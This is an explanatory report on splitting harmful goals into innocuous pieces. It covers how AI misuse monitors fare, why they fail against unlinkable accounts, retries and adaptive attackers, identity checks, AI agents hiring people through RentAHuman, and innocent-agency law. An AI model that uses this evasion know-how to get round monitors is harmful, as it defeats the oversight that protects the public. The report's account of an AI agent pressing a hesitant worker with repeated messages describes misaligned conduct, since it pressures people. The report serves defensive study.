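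On test traffic from a collection of 3.62 million requests, TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of harmful goals and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of honest requests. The false-block rate is per request, not per goal, so longer honest tasks are more likely to be interrupted. If each request in an honest sequence of six has a 0.2% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.998^6$, or about 1.2%. The first piece of a harmful plan always passes because there is nothing earlier to compare it with. On average, the first block came between the second and third pieces, which is early enough only if the planner needs the later pieces.

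Sun and colleagues also tried a monitor modelled on DecomposedHarm's, which read a fixed window of recent requests. It wrongly flagged more than 10% of honest requests when requests from many users were mixed together. The original design assumes a single user's conversation, so this result is more a reason not to use it in other settings than evidence of a flaw in the design.

Monitors can also run out of memory. One graphics chip in the test system could hold about 6 million past requests, and the system could process 1,700 requests a second. At that speed, the chip fills up in about an hour. TwinGate worked almost as well with room for only a quarter of the traffic when it merged similar old requests, but catching an attacker who spreads five subtasks over two weeks would require much more storage. Keeping people's requests for that long also reduces their privacy, as Sun and colleagues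 acknowledge.

### A thousand false alarms for each catch

Suppose one sequence of requests in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 93% of harmful sequences and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million sequences, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 93 of them. It also flags 99,999 of the 9,999,900 harmless sequences, which is about 1,075 false alarms for each real catch, so a flagged customer is almost certainly innocent.

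In general, if a share $p$ of sequences is harmful, and the monitor catches a share $r$ of those and flags a share $f$ of honest ones, then

$$\text{false alarms per catch} = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,r}$$

Improving $r$ from 93% to 100% would only reduce the number from 1,075 to 1,000, while cutting $f$ to a tenth of its value would reduce it to about 108. The false alarm rate therefore matters much more than the catch rate, although papers tend to put the catch rate first. In 2000, Axelsson described the same difficulty for software that detects computer break-ins.

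The next table applies the formula to the monitors above, keeping the assumption of one harmful plan in 100,000 sequences or conversations.

| Monitor | Harmful plans caught | Honest users flagged | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 93% | 1% | about 1,100 |
| Pramod and colleagues' sequential monitor | 95.6% | 10% | about 10,500 |
| Transcript grouping, at a hundred to one | 65.8% | 1.47% | about 2,200 |
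| TwinGate, six requests per sequence | 76% | 1.2% | about 1,600 |

These figures are rough because the tests used different attacks and different honest traffic. An operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then catch fewer attacks. At all of these operating points, blocking people automatically would still punish far more honest users than dishonest ones.

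Human review is the usual answer. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer in the worked example would spend about 90 hours on each real catch. That might be worthwhile to stop a plot to kill people, but hardly to stop a parcel theft. Reviewers have less work when they can judge conversations in groups. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that sorts conversations with Claude into clusters, and a few designated staff reviewed the suspicious clusters. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. A reviewer can deal with hundreds of such conversations in one decision, but five different errands for one theft wouldn't form such a cluster.

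An automatic second check can reduce the number of alerts before anyone reads them. If it removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, the reviewer sees about 60 false alarms per catch instead of 1,075, but the share of harmful sequences caught drops from 93% to 83.7%. If it removes only half of the false alarms, nearly 600 per catch remain.

The less favourable figure may be more accurate when both checks use the same record. The honest customers who reach the second check are those whose orders look most like a crime, so whatever misled the first monitor is likely to mislead the second, and perhaps the human reviewer too. A second check is more useful if it brings in new information. For example, a reviewer could ask the haulier for the delivery booking that explains the photograph. But asking takes time, so the service must either make the customer wait for the van or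 let the booking go ahead and risk learning the answer too late.

### All the pieces in one place

The good catch rates also depend on how much of the history the monitor can observe. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that DecomposedHarm's monitor and TurnGate succeed when they observe the whole history from which the planner combines answers. In both studies, all the pieces of a plan arrive in one conversation. Transcript grouping and TwinGate don't need the pieces to come from one account, but the pieces still have to reach the same service, and something in their text has to connect them.

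## When the pieces come from accounts nobody can link

If a planner sends each piece from a different account and the service can't link the accounts, no rule based on the requests alone can reliably stop the plan without also refusing many honest users. Sun and colleagues prove this in their paper on unlinkable identities, and the proof holds even for a defender far better than any that exists. A service can avoid this trade-off only by learning something that the requests don't contain, such as who is behind each account, or by limiting what users can do with the answers.

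Ordinary monitors already miss most attacks whose pieces are spread over separate accounts. Brown and colleagues built a test attack in which a weaker model planned the solution to a hard security problem and sent the pieces to GPT-5.2 through separate accounts. A standard monitor caught nearly every attack whose pieces arrived in one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over accounts. The weaker model solved none of the problems alone and 36.7% to 40.0% of them with GPT-5.2's help.

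### Two worlds with the same record

Sun and colleagues use "linkable group" to mean all the requests that a service can tie together using accounts, timing, network routes and similar clues. They use "access coalition" to mean a party that can combine all the answers it receives. The two often differ. A thief with five accounts is one coalition with five linkable groups, while ten colleagues who share a login may be ten coalitions in one linkable group. A split goal succeeds when one coalition has every piece, but the service can observe only the linkable groups.

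The central argument compares two possible worlds. With the gallery theft, it goes like this:

1. Five new accounts each order one thing: a photograph of the loading bay, a van, crates, uniforms or a gallery visit.
2. In one world, all five accounts belong to the thief. In the other, they belong to a haulier, a family moving house, a sculptor, a cleaning firm and a tourist, who never meet.
3. The wording, timing and account details are identical in both worlds.
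4. A rule that decides from those details therefore makes the same five decisions in both. (If the rule involves chance, imagine the same dice rolls in each world.)
5. If the rule allows everything, the thief gets all five pieces. If it refuses the van, it stops the thief in one world and strands the family in the other.

More computing power doesn't help, because the model's draft answers, its internal activations and any suspicion score all come from the same requests and so are the same in both worlds. Refusing everyone would stop the thief, but it still wouldn't show which world the service was in.

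Real accounts often leave clues that link them. When testers attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor under 1,159 user IDs, it flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same attempts. A careless planner's accounts may therefore be linkable in practice, but the two-worlds argument assumes a careful planner who leaves no such clues.

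### One attempt per piece

Sun and colleagues then work out how well an ideal defender could do. This defender recognises exactly what each request provides and remembers every request, but doesn't know who combines the answers. Suppose that the planner sends each piece once, and that nothing distinguishes it from honest requests for the same thing. The lowest share of attacks that can succeed is then

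$$\text{attack success} = \max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}$$

Here $B$ is the average number of honest requests that the defender blocks. Each harmful task has a piece that the fewest honest users want, and $D$ is the number of honest requests for that piece, summed over all the tasks.

Suppose the gallery theft is the only harmful task, and 50 honest customers order photographs of loading bays in the same month, while hundreds order each of the other things. Then $D$ is 50. A defender who refuses all such photographs with 20% probability turns away ten honest customers on average and stops the thief one time in five. To stop the thief every time, the defender must also turn away all 50 honest customers.

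The trade-off improves if honest users are recognisable. If the same haulage firms order these photographs every week from long-standing accounts, the service can trust those accounts and refuse newcomers, which inconveniences each firm only once. In Sun and colleagues' data, to stop all single-attempt attacks, the ideal defender had to refuse 17.54% of comparable honest requests when all of those requests came from new accounts, but about 0.80% when honest users of each kind shared one stable, recognisable group. For random groupings between these extremes, a rule against newcomers that refused 1% of honest requests still let through a median of 80.24% of attacks.

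A business service with regular customers is therefore in a better position than one that rents vans to families who move house once a decade.

### Retries and what the planner learns from them

After a refusal, a planner can ask again in different words or from another account. Let $r_i$ be the chance that the best way of asking for piece $i$ gets through. With $R$ independent attempts per piece, the chance of getting everything is

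$$\prod_i \left[1 - (1 - r_i)^R\right]$$

This approaches 1 as $R$ grows, unless the service always refuses one of the pieces. Retries also help attackers in the case that favours the defender, where customers are recognisable. There, a defender who could refuse 1% of honest requests stopped every attack limited to one attempt, but 37.09% of attacks succeeded with two attempts and 92.10% with sixteen.

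That calculation counts every refusal, including repeat refusals of the same honest person. If a service instead counts each customer once, and only when all their attempts fail, retries don't change the ideal defender's limit. But the service then has to refuse the same honest people every time they ask.

The planner also learns from each decision which approach works. The service learns nothing comparable, because it can't tell whether a refusal stopped a thief or a family. Sun and colleagues tested this with Thompson sampling, a standard learning method that tries several options and gradually favours those that have succeeded. Across 3,072 simulated settings, an attacker with one fixed strategy had a median success rate of 47.2%. One that learned only from "allow" and "block" reached 99.4%, and one that knew all the probabilities in advance reached 99.8%. The defences stayed the same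 while the attacker learned, so a service that kept changing its rules might slow the learning.

### Ten policies and 91 tasks

The main experiment measured how close real monitors come to the ideal. It used synthetic programming tasks about computer security, run only in a sealed test environment. A task qualified only if two commercial models refused it when asked directly, an uncensored local model couldn't complete it alone, and the protected service supplied working code for each piece.

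Sun and colleagues kept the 91 tasks whose pieces all had at least ten honest counterparts. Completing these tasks takes 365 operations, each a single piece of program functionality. The dataset also includes 11,393 honest requests for the same operations and 1.5 million requests that represent unrelated traffic. An acceptable policy could refuse at most 1% of the honest requests for the same operations and 0.5% of the unrelated requests.

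The table shows results on 21 tasks held back for the final test, with one attempt per piece. Several policies are adapted from the monitors in earlier studies.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Honest requests for the same operations refused | Within both caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.61% | 1.32% | No |
| Granite Guardian, a guard model | 100% | 0% | Yes |
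| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Transcript grouping, after Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Cumulative monitor, after DecomposedHarm | 97.64% | 0.64% | Yes |
| Language model comparing requests with known harmful tasks | 94.44% | 1.38% | No |
| Separate record-keeper and judge | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Matching requests to known operations | 93.88% | 1.42% | No |
| Perfect recognition, one record for all users | 0% | 22.34% | No |

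None of the ten policies both stopped attacks and stayed within the caps. The last policy had an exact list of which request provides which operation, which no real service has. With one record for all users, it stopped every attack but refused more than a fifth of comparable honest requests. Keeping a separate record for each account eliminated those refusals, but the policy then stopped no attacks. A reference policy that also had information on who combined the answers stopped every attack and blocked no honest requests.

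Recognising the operations was easier than telling the attacker's requests from honest ones. Five of eight scoring methods separated requests for the operations from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. But across 1,381 threshold settings on unfamiliar tasks, the median policy blocked the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as honest requests for the same operations.

The four monitors that used a language model as judge relied on a small one with 2 billion parameters, and unlike some of the original systems, they couldn't read the answers. A company could do better at recognition, but it would still face the problem that made the policy with perfect recognition fail.

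These results look much worse than Brown and colleagues' results, most likely because the honest traffic differed. Brown and colleagues' harmless conversations were ordinary programming and web tasks, so attacks stood out, whereas Sun and colleagues surrounded each piece of an attack with honest requests for exactly the same thing. On unfamiliar tasks with about 11.6 such requests for every attack request, every policy within the caps let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them on the second. With only one honest request per attack request, the cumulative monitor let through 39.77% of attacks on the first attempt and 84.16% after five attempts.

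### Assumptions, and who bears the false blocks

The proof assumes that the accounts are unlinkable, that honest users want every piece, and that the planner can get the pieces only from the service. The last assumption favours the defender, since the gallery thief can photograph the loading bay in person. The experiment covers only computer security tasks, and its honest users are constructed because public data doesn't show who combines answers outside a service. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often such attacks happen or how many would succeed against a particular company.

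The result also depends on the choice of the 1% cap, which covers only honest people who want the same operations as the attacker. In one test, their requests made up 0.061% of honest traffic. The policy with perfect recognition would have stopped every single-attempt attack while refusing 0.0155% of all honest requests. Sun and colleagues warn that measuring refusals against all honest traffic understates the defence's burden on honest users. An operator might still accept the policy for dangerous operations that are rarely needed, but about a quarter of honest requests for them would fail. In security work, many of those requests would come from people who protect computers.

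### Why a whitelist has the same limit

The ideal defender has access to the wording a category whitelist relies on and the full history of every linkable group. Sun and colleagues prove that no policy with less information can outperform it, so the limit also applies to a whitelist, even one combined with a monitor that remembers requests.

A plain whitelist also allows only the two extremes. It can accept every request for loading-bay photographs and never stop the thief, or reject every request and turn away all 50 honest customers. The experiment's percentages don't carry over because it used pieces of code rather than errands, but the same trade-off applies.

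The limit doesn't apply if at least one piece is something no honest user of the service needs, because the gate can refuse it without affecting those users. That piece is the necessary step described earlier, and a narrow whitelist is well suited to blocking it. A gate can also avoid the limit by using facts from outside the requests. Sun and colleagues' suggestions include payment, rate limits, reliable links between accounts, narrower permissions and control over how people receive and use answers.

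### Checking who is behind an account

Verifying identity can show that five accounts belong to one customer. The service can then put all the thief's orders in one record, where a stateful monitor might connect them. The monitor will still raise false alarms about honest customers who order the same things.

AI companies now check some users' identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes requests for identification in "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' rules, describes a stricter requirement for organisations that use OpenAI's programming interface. They must verify themselves with an identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Checks on ordinary users are selective, so a planner who sends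 only everyday errands may never face one.

The strictest checks are for advanced work in computer security, where ordinary safeguards block many honest requests. OpenAI's programme is Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program gives early access to governments, healthcare providers and other high-priority defenders. As of early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had the following tiers.

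| Tier | Who can apply | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity check; hardware security key for individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, limited to internal security work |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; multi-factor login |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of security work; background checks |
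| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government |

Approval makes a large difference. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through the Red tier, completed 95.0% of advanced security requests in an internal test. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access.

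But those figures are for requests that openly state the user's goal. A planner whose pieces pass the ordinary safeguards doesn't need to join a programme. The programmes are more useful against splitting by their own members, because they tie access to a known person or organisation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires members to let the company retain their data, with some exemptions, so that it can monitor misuse. OpenAI forbids members to resell access or pass it on to customers. Without such a rule, many strangers could send requests through one verified account, which would no longer identify who was making them.

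Identity checks require honest users to give up some privacy. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona, the outside company that runs the checks, collects templates of facial geometry, which count as biometric data. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as an alternative. In principle, these could prove that an account belongs to one distinct person without revealing who that person is.

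The other drawback is limited access. Neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers, which shuts out independent researchers who do offensive testing. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must show Anthropic, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. The target for a Red Team decision is two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. People without access face the ordinary safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates across the leading models. Biologists have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, open only to select institutions, acknowledges that standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers.

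### Making new accounts expensive

A service that doesn't want to identify everyone could charge for each new account. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, attackers could try each piece up to five times and sent every request from a new identity. They needed an average of 3.45 to 5.42 requests per harmful task, depending on the defence. At $10 an account, the average task would cost them at most about $54. Such a fee would discourage pranks but not the theft of valuable paintings, and every honest newcomer would have to pay it too.

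Fees are more effective against an attacker that is still learning its strategy. Sun and colleagues let their attacker observe 2,048 decisions before they froze its strategy, which would cost about $20,000 if every request needed a new $10 account. A planner could save money by reusing accounts, but the service could then link requests from the same account.

OpenAI's 90-day rule would slow down a planner who has only one identity document. Verifying five organisations would take at least 360 days, and the shared document would give OpenAI a way to link them. Using documents from five different people would avoid both problems, so the rule mainly forces the planner to recruit helpers or obtain false papers.

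### Narrower permission and control over answers

Permission can also depend on a purpose that someone other than the user confirms. If only the gallery and its approved hauliers could order photographs of its loading bay, the service could refuse everyone else with little inconvenience to honest customers. This makes $D$ small in the formula.

The security programmes partly address this. OpenAI requires members to use the organisation and project named in their approval, and to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic requires in-house red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Both rules rely heavily on the applicant's word. They would work better if the system's owner confirmed the permission directly and the AI agent couldn't reach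 any other system.

A service can keep users from combining its answers by controlling what they receive. If it runs the code it writes in a closed environment and never hands that code over, a user can't join it to pieces from another account. Anthropic has a milder version of this for security firms that serve clients. The firm's staff operate the model and review the finished work, and the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Reviewers who know the client can use information that isn't in the requests, though a client could still split a job among several firms.

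This approach works for code and data that stay inside a system, but it can't do much about a van, which is useful to the thief only once it leaves the service's control.

### Several companies with different rules

Each of these measures covers only the company that adopts it. If the thief passes an honest identity check at five AI companies and places one order with each, the two-worlds argument applies again, with companies in place of accounts.

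The planner can also choose the company with the least strict access requirements for each piece. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, while OpenAI was trying to make its security tools more widely available to people who passed its checks.

A government can set one access standard for several companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the US administration, and that Anthropic could release its strongest security model only to a small group. OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default and that it expected a wider release within weeks. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*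 describes uncertainty about a "trusted partner" programme for early access to new models. A shared list of approved customers could keep some planners away from the strongest models, but it wouldn't combine the customers' requests or affect an open model that a planner runs at home.

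## When the pieces are jobs for hired people

A category whitelist would block few of the jobs that an AI agent might hire people to do as parts of a harmful goal, because photography, deliveries and phone calls are ordinary work. But a worker may notice something odd and ask about it, refuse the job or report it, a check that software alone doesn't provide. Nobody knows how often workers would do this, and people disagree about whether the risk makes such crimes impractical.

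### How an AI agent hires someone

RentAHuman, the marketplace where AI agents post jobs for people, opened in February 2026. An AI agent connects through an API, which is an interface for software, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link AI models to outside tools. RentAHuman's homepage and API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a profile of the software interface, describe roughly these steps:

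1. The AI agent searches workers' profiles, or posts a job that states the task, the place, the pay and the proof it wants.
2. People apply, and the AI agent messages them and picks one.
3. The AI agent pays by card or in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. The marketplace holds the money in escrow, so the worker gets it only once the customer approves the work.
4. The worker does the job and sends proof, such as a photograph.
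5. The AI agent approves the proof, which releases the money.

The results of a job can go directly into another program. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied the marketplace's first two weeks and found that a system called GroundAssist had posted seven phone-call jobs. Workers were asked to call a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address, where software collected it.

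Workers know much less than the customer does. A posting gives the task and the pay but not the purpose. Even the customer's identity is uncertain. In the study, 300 of the 303 postings were labeled "human", although 99 had arrived through software, and one account used three different names. Someone who took the gallery thief's photography job would learn which loading bay to photograph but nothing about a van.

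### RentAHuman by late 2026

By December 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles but far fewer jobs. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reports a search of three such marketplaces on one day at the end of May. The search returned 980 listings from RentAHuman, one from a rival and none from the third site. Removing advertisements and other entries that weren't tasks left 779 listings, over half of them already cancelled. Of the 779, 48.5% required action in the physical world and 37.1% called for a photograph as proof.

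Most customers seem to be people. Labels on only 72 of the 779 listings named an AI agent or bot as the customer, although nobody verifies these labels. The founder, Alexander Liteplo, said in October that humans who run or use AI agents still post most of the jobs (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). The company has three staff and has used the marketplace to collect data for robotics firms and to help an AI run a laundromat, according to *RentAHuman*, a profile by the company's investor, Y Combinator.

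On its homepage, the company suggests a few uses and then invites customers to "post anything". Some of its known controls apply to people rather than job types. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, citing WIRED, describes paid verification and staff who settle disputes by hand. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer describes signing up as a worker and learning during registration that jobs were unavailable in Iran.

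Other marketplaces publish blacklists. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, prohibits phishing and asking workers for their email addresses, and AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Content & Acceptable Use Policy* bans fraud and stalking. Fiverr's *Community Standards* go further and forbid any request related to illegal activity. The thief's van booking would break Fiverr's rule, but a moderator couldn't tell that from the posting.

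### What 303 postings contained

On 20 February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 public postings on RentAHuman. Of these, 47 came through MCP and 52 through the API, together 32.7% of the total. A person can use either channel, so this doesn't prove that AI agents wrote them. But some accounts posted very quickly, including one that posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. The true share of automated postings could also be higher, because a program that operates a web browser would look like a human customer.

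The two researchers separately marked each posting as a security concern or not, then sorted the concerning ones into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Postings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews as someone else |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Photograph a glacier and record the exact location |
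| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assist with a one-time password |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The study's median price of $25 per worker covers nearly all the postings, abusive or not. Four of the six classes paid $13 or less. At $25 each, five workers would cost the gallery thief $125, plus the van and supplies.

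Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. The classes add up to 35 postings, but the later test of screening rules counts 51 abusive ones, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also reports strong agreement between the coders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86), although the 24 disagreements it mentions would put kappa at 0.84 at most. The counts are therefore best treated as approximate. They also cover an unusual fortnight, since more than half of the postings dated from launch week.

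Reconnaissance is the largest class and the hardest to judge. It includes the library calls and the glacier photograph, which may have been innocent. The coders marked them as concerning because the same method could gather information about any place. A marketplace that rejected jobs for that reason would have to reject many legitimate jobs too.

### Seven rules and one error

After finishing the coding, Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules. These looked for:

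- words about creating accounts
- shared passwords
- contact or payment outside the marketplace
- requests for help with login codes
- signs of impersonation or secrecy
- many places at low pay
- paid social media follows

Together the rules flagged 52 postings, of which 51 were abusive and one was harmless.

This score probably overstates how well the rules would work on new postings. The researchers wrote the rules after reading all 303 postings, then tested the rules on the same postings. They also reconsidered two borderline postings after a rule flagged them, and counted both as abusive. They didn't count obvious tests and spam as errors.

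Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that the abuse was also crude. Some customers openly asked for 100 accounts with a shared password, and the rule about many places at low pay accounted for 35 of the 52 flags. The researchers expect a more careful customer to get past the rules by rewording requests, keeping messages on the marketplace and splitting one large posting into several small ones.

The gallery thief wouldn't even have to reword the jobs. Each one needs one worker at ordinary pay and involves no password or outside contact, and none of the seven rules covers photographs, van bookings or deliveries.

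### A whitelist for hired work

A category whitelist would handle the crudest postings better than the seven rules do. No sensible list would include impersonating a job candidate or helping with someone's login codes, so the gate would reject those requests even when they were worded in unfamiliar ways. But a customer could still mislabel a job. Pérez Colomé quotes Liteplo saying that people post software-testing jobs, and a gate that relied on the customer's label might accept bulk account creation as "software testing".

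The thief can label every job truthfully. Taking pictures of the loading bay is photography, bringing crates and uniforms to an address is delivery, and a worker can book the van and the gallery visit in two phone calls. A marketplace that dropped photography would lose customers who want a shopfront or product display checked. It would also have to decide what to do about the 37.1% of listings that ask for a photograph as proof that some other job was done.

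The company that runs the AI agent can also limit what the agent does on the marketplace. Sazabi's *RentAHuman*, a guide to connecting Sazabi's AI agent to the marketplace, describes a read-only setting and separate switches for each tool. These let a customer allow the agent to search for workers but not post jobs or release payments. The switches don't sort jobs by type, though.

Permission to hire a person is as broad as permission to run code. An AI agent whose whitelist leaves out vehicle hire could still pay someone to hire a van. To prevent this, the operator has to check both the tool and the job against the whitelist. An agent that may only buy office supplies could then pay people only to collect office supplies.

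### The worker as a check

A worker at the loading bay can notice things that aren't in the job posting, such as that the building is an art gallery and that the customer keeps asking for closer pictures of the locks. A haulier checking only whether a lorry would fit wouldn't need those pictures, so the worker could ask why the customer wants them, and might not believe the answer.

If the worker reports the job, the planner can't undo that by trying again, as with a refusal from a gate. Suppose a plan uses $n$ workers and each independently reports it with probability $q$. The chance of at least one report is

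$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With five workers, this is 22.6% if $q$ is 5% and 67.2% if $q$ is 20%. So using more workers increases the planner's risk, unless the smaller jobs also look more innocent.

Neither Mehta and Deshkumar nor YeckehZaare could estimate $q$, because they studied postings, not what workers did. The few available examples suggest that many people need little explanation. One posting in Porto offered €9 to walk in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it. It gave no reason, but Pérez Colomé reports that someone did it. Among the February postings, 87 people applied for one of the bulk account jobs and 79 for the job involving login codes. Some may have backed out later, but both requests looked far more suspicious than a van booking.

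A worker who feels uneasy may also decline, and the planner can then hire someone else. The median posting in February drew 29 applications. AI agents can also be persistent. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers and marketing materials. The AI agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. The messages put him off, but someone who needed the money might have given in.

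Marketplaces could make it easier for workers to spot harmful plans. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend accurately labeling jobs posted by software and putting warnings on risky types of job. A marketplace could also show applicants the customer's other open jobs, though honest customers would lose some privacy. The photographer would then find out about the van if the thief had used the same account for both jobs. Workers' reports also need to reach someone who can stop the remaining jobs, because a police officer who hears only about an odd photograph has little to act on.

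### Would such a crime work?

Sceptics replying to Krook online doubt that a planner could use hired people to commit much serious crime without some of them catching on. They also point out that human planners could already hire people this way, and that it hasn't become a huge problem. Older studies cited by Mehta and Deshkumar support the claim that humans could already do this. Years before AI agents could post jobs, the studies found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as creating accounts or manipulating social media.

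One reply is that the AI agent would first have to work out what to hide from workers to keep them ignorant of a crime, and a well-trained model might refuse at that point. This could help when a user states the whole goal, as in JURIST's example of someone who asks an AI agent to find out everything about another person's daily routine. The agent sends one worker to note when the person leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address the person visits, and a third to check which car is parked outside at night. The gallery thief avoids this safeguard by dividing up the plan before giving the agent any of it.

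Many workers would probably wonder why a stranger wanted to know when someone leaves a building, even though JURIST calls these errands harmless-looking. That supports the sceptics. But customers do at least post such jobs. One of the February postings asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face.

The main answer to the sceptics is that software makes recruiting easier. Criminals used to look for helpers through dark-web forums, encrypted chats and personal contacts, which took time and limited how many people they could use. Mehta and Deshkumar argue that a public marketplace with an API removes much of this effort. JURIST adds that software can write hundreds of small jobs in the time a person takes to write one email. An AI agent can also choose the workers, answer their questions and check their proof, so the planner never has to talk to them.

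This saves the gallery thief very little work, because he or she could post five jobs by hand in an evening. It saves much more for someone who wants a thousand fake accounts or the daily routines of 50 people. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case about a single complicated crime than about harm made up of many small, similar jobs. Most of the clear abuse in the February postings was repetitive work of that kind. Mehta and Deshkumar describe crimes that combine several unwitting workers only as scenarios, and they didn't trace any posting to a larger plan. But a reader can't tell from a posting for a photograph what the customer will do with it, so their study could easily have missed such a plan.

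Hiring through a marketplace also leaves evidence. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* describes a hypothetical AI agent that pays every worker from a single wallet, which would let investigators connect the jobs. But the payment record can have gaps. When one of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a posting and sent a screenshot as proof, the customer neither accepted the application nor paid. If the jobs lead police to the planner, the case will depend on what the planner intended, even if the workers knew too little to be guilty.

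## How criminal law reaches a planner who acts through others

The law treats a planner who gets an unwitting person to carry out a crime as the one who committed it. Lawyers call this rule innocent agency, and courts have used it since the sixteenth century. It works well for poisonings, smuggled parcels and false accounts, but less well for crimes that seem to require the offender to act in person or hold a particular job. Unlike a whitelist gate, a court can consider all the pieces of a plan together and decide what the planner intended, but it usually does so after the harm is done.

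### Why courts needed the rule

English law traditionally separated principals, who committed a crime, from accessories, who helped or encouraged them. Nobody could be an accessory without a guilty principal. If a woman tricked a nurse into poisoning a child, the nurse had no guilty mind and so wasn't a murderer, which meant the woman couldn't be an accessory. Courts therefore treated the woman herself as the principal. The High Court of Australia's *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004) repeats the reason a jury heard in 1633, which was that without this rule "a man should be murdered and there should be no principal".

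Alldridge (1990), in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency*, gives a more cynical history. Alldridge thinks the doctrine grew out of a procedural rule, abolished in 1826, that prevented courts from indicting an accessory until they had convicted the principal. Because of that rule, judges in the early cases had to convict the planner as a principal or not at all.

The High Court quotes a definition from the Law Commission for England and Wales. Combined with the usual need for a guilty mind, it gives three requirements:

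- The planner intentionally causes the physical elements of an offence, and another person carries out some or all of them.
- The other person is innocent, because he or she lacks either the guilty mind or the legal capacity for the crime, as a young child does.
- The planner has the guilty mind that the offence requires.

The law treats causing an offence as more than helping someone commit it. *11.3 Innocent agency*, the Australian Attorney-General's Department's guide to the government's criminal code, uses drunk driving as an example. A passenger who gives a driver alcohol with the driver's knowledge has only helped with the offence, but one who secretly adds alcohol to the driver's drink has caused it.

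Two of the High Court judges preferred the term "innocent instrument", because "agent" usually means someone with authority to act for another person. An innocent agent doesn't need that authority and may never have met the planner.

The rule isn't needed for the gallery thief, because none of the five errands is a physical element of theft. The thief takes the paintings personally and is guilty in the ordinary way. The rule would matter if the thief sent a removals firm to collect the paintings with forged paperwork. The movers would take the paintings believing that the owner had agreed, and the thief would be guilty of the theft they unknowingly carried out.

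### From a poisoned apple to an airport counter

The classic case dates from the 1570s. *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, a digest of the case, describes a man who wanted to kill his wife and gave her a poisoned apple. She gave it to their child, who ate it and died. The court found the man guilty of murdering the child, whom he had not meant to harm, and held his wife innocent because she didn't know about the poison.

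In *Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and put it away, but the nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder, although she had never asked the boy to do anything.

Alldridge argues that these convictions don't need a special doctrine. He calls murder a result-crime, meaning that it consists of causing a result by any means. Each parent acted with intent to kill, and the act caused a death. The unwitting person is only a link in the chain of causes, like a driver who can't avoid hitting someone who has been pushed into the road. On this view, splitting a murder among people who know nothing about it gives the planner no legal protection.

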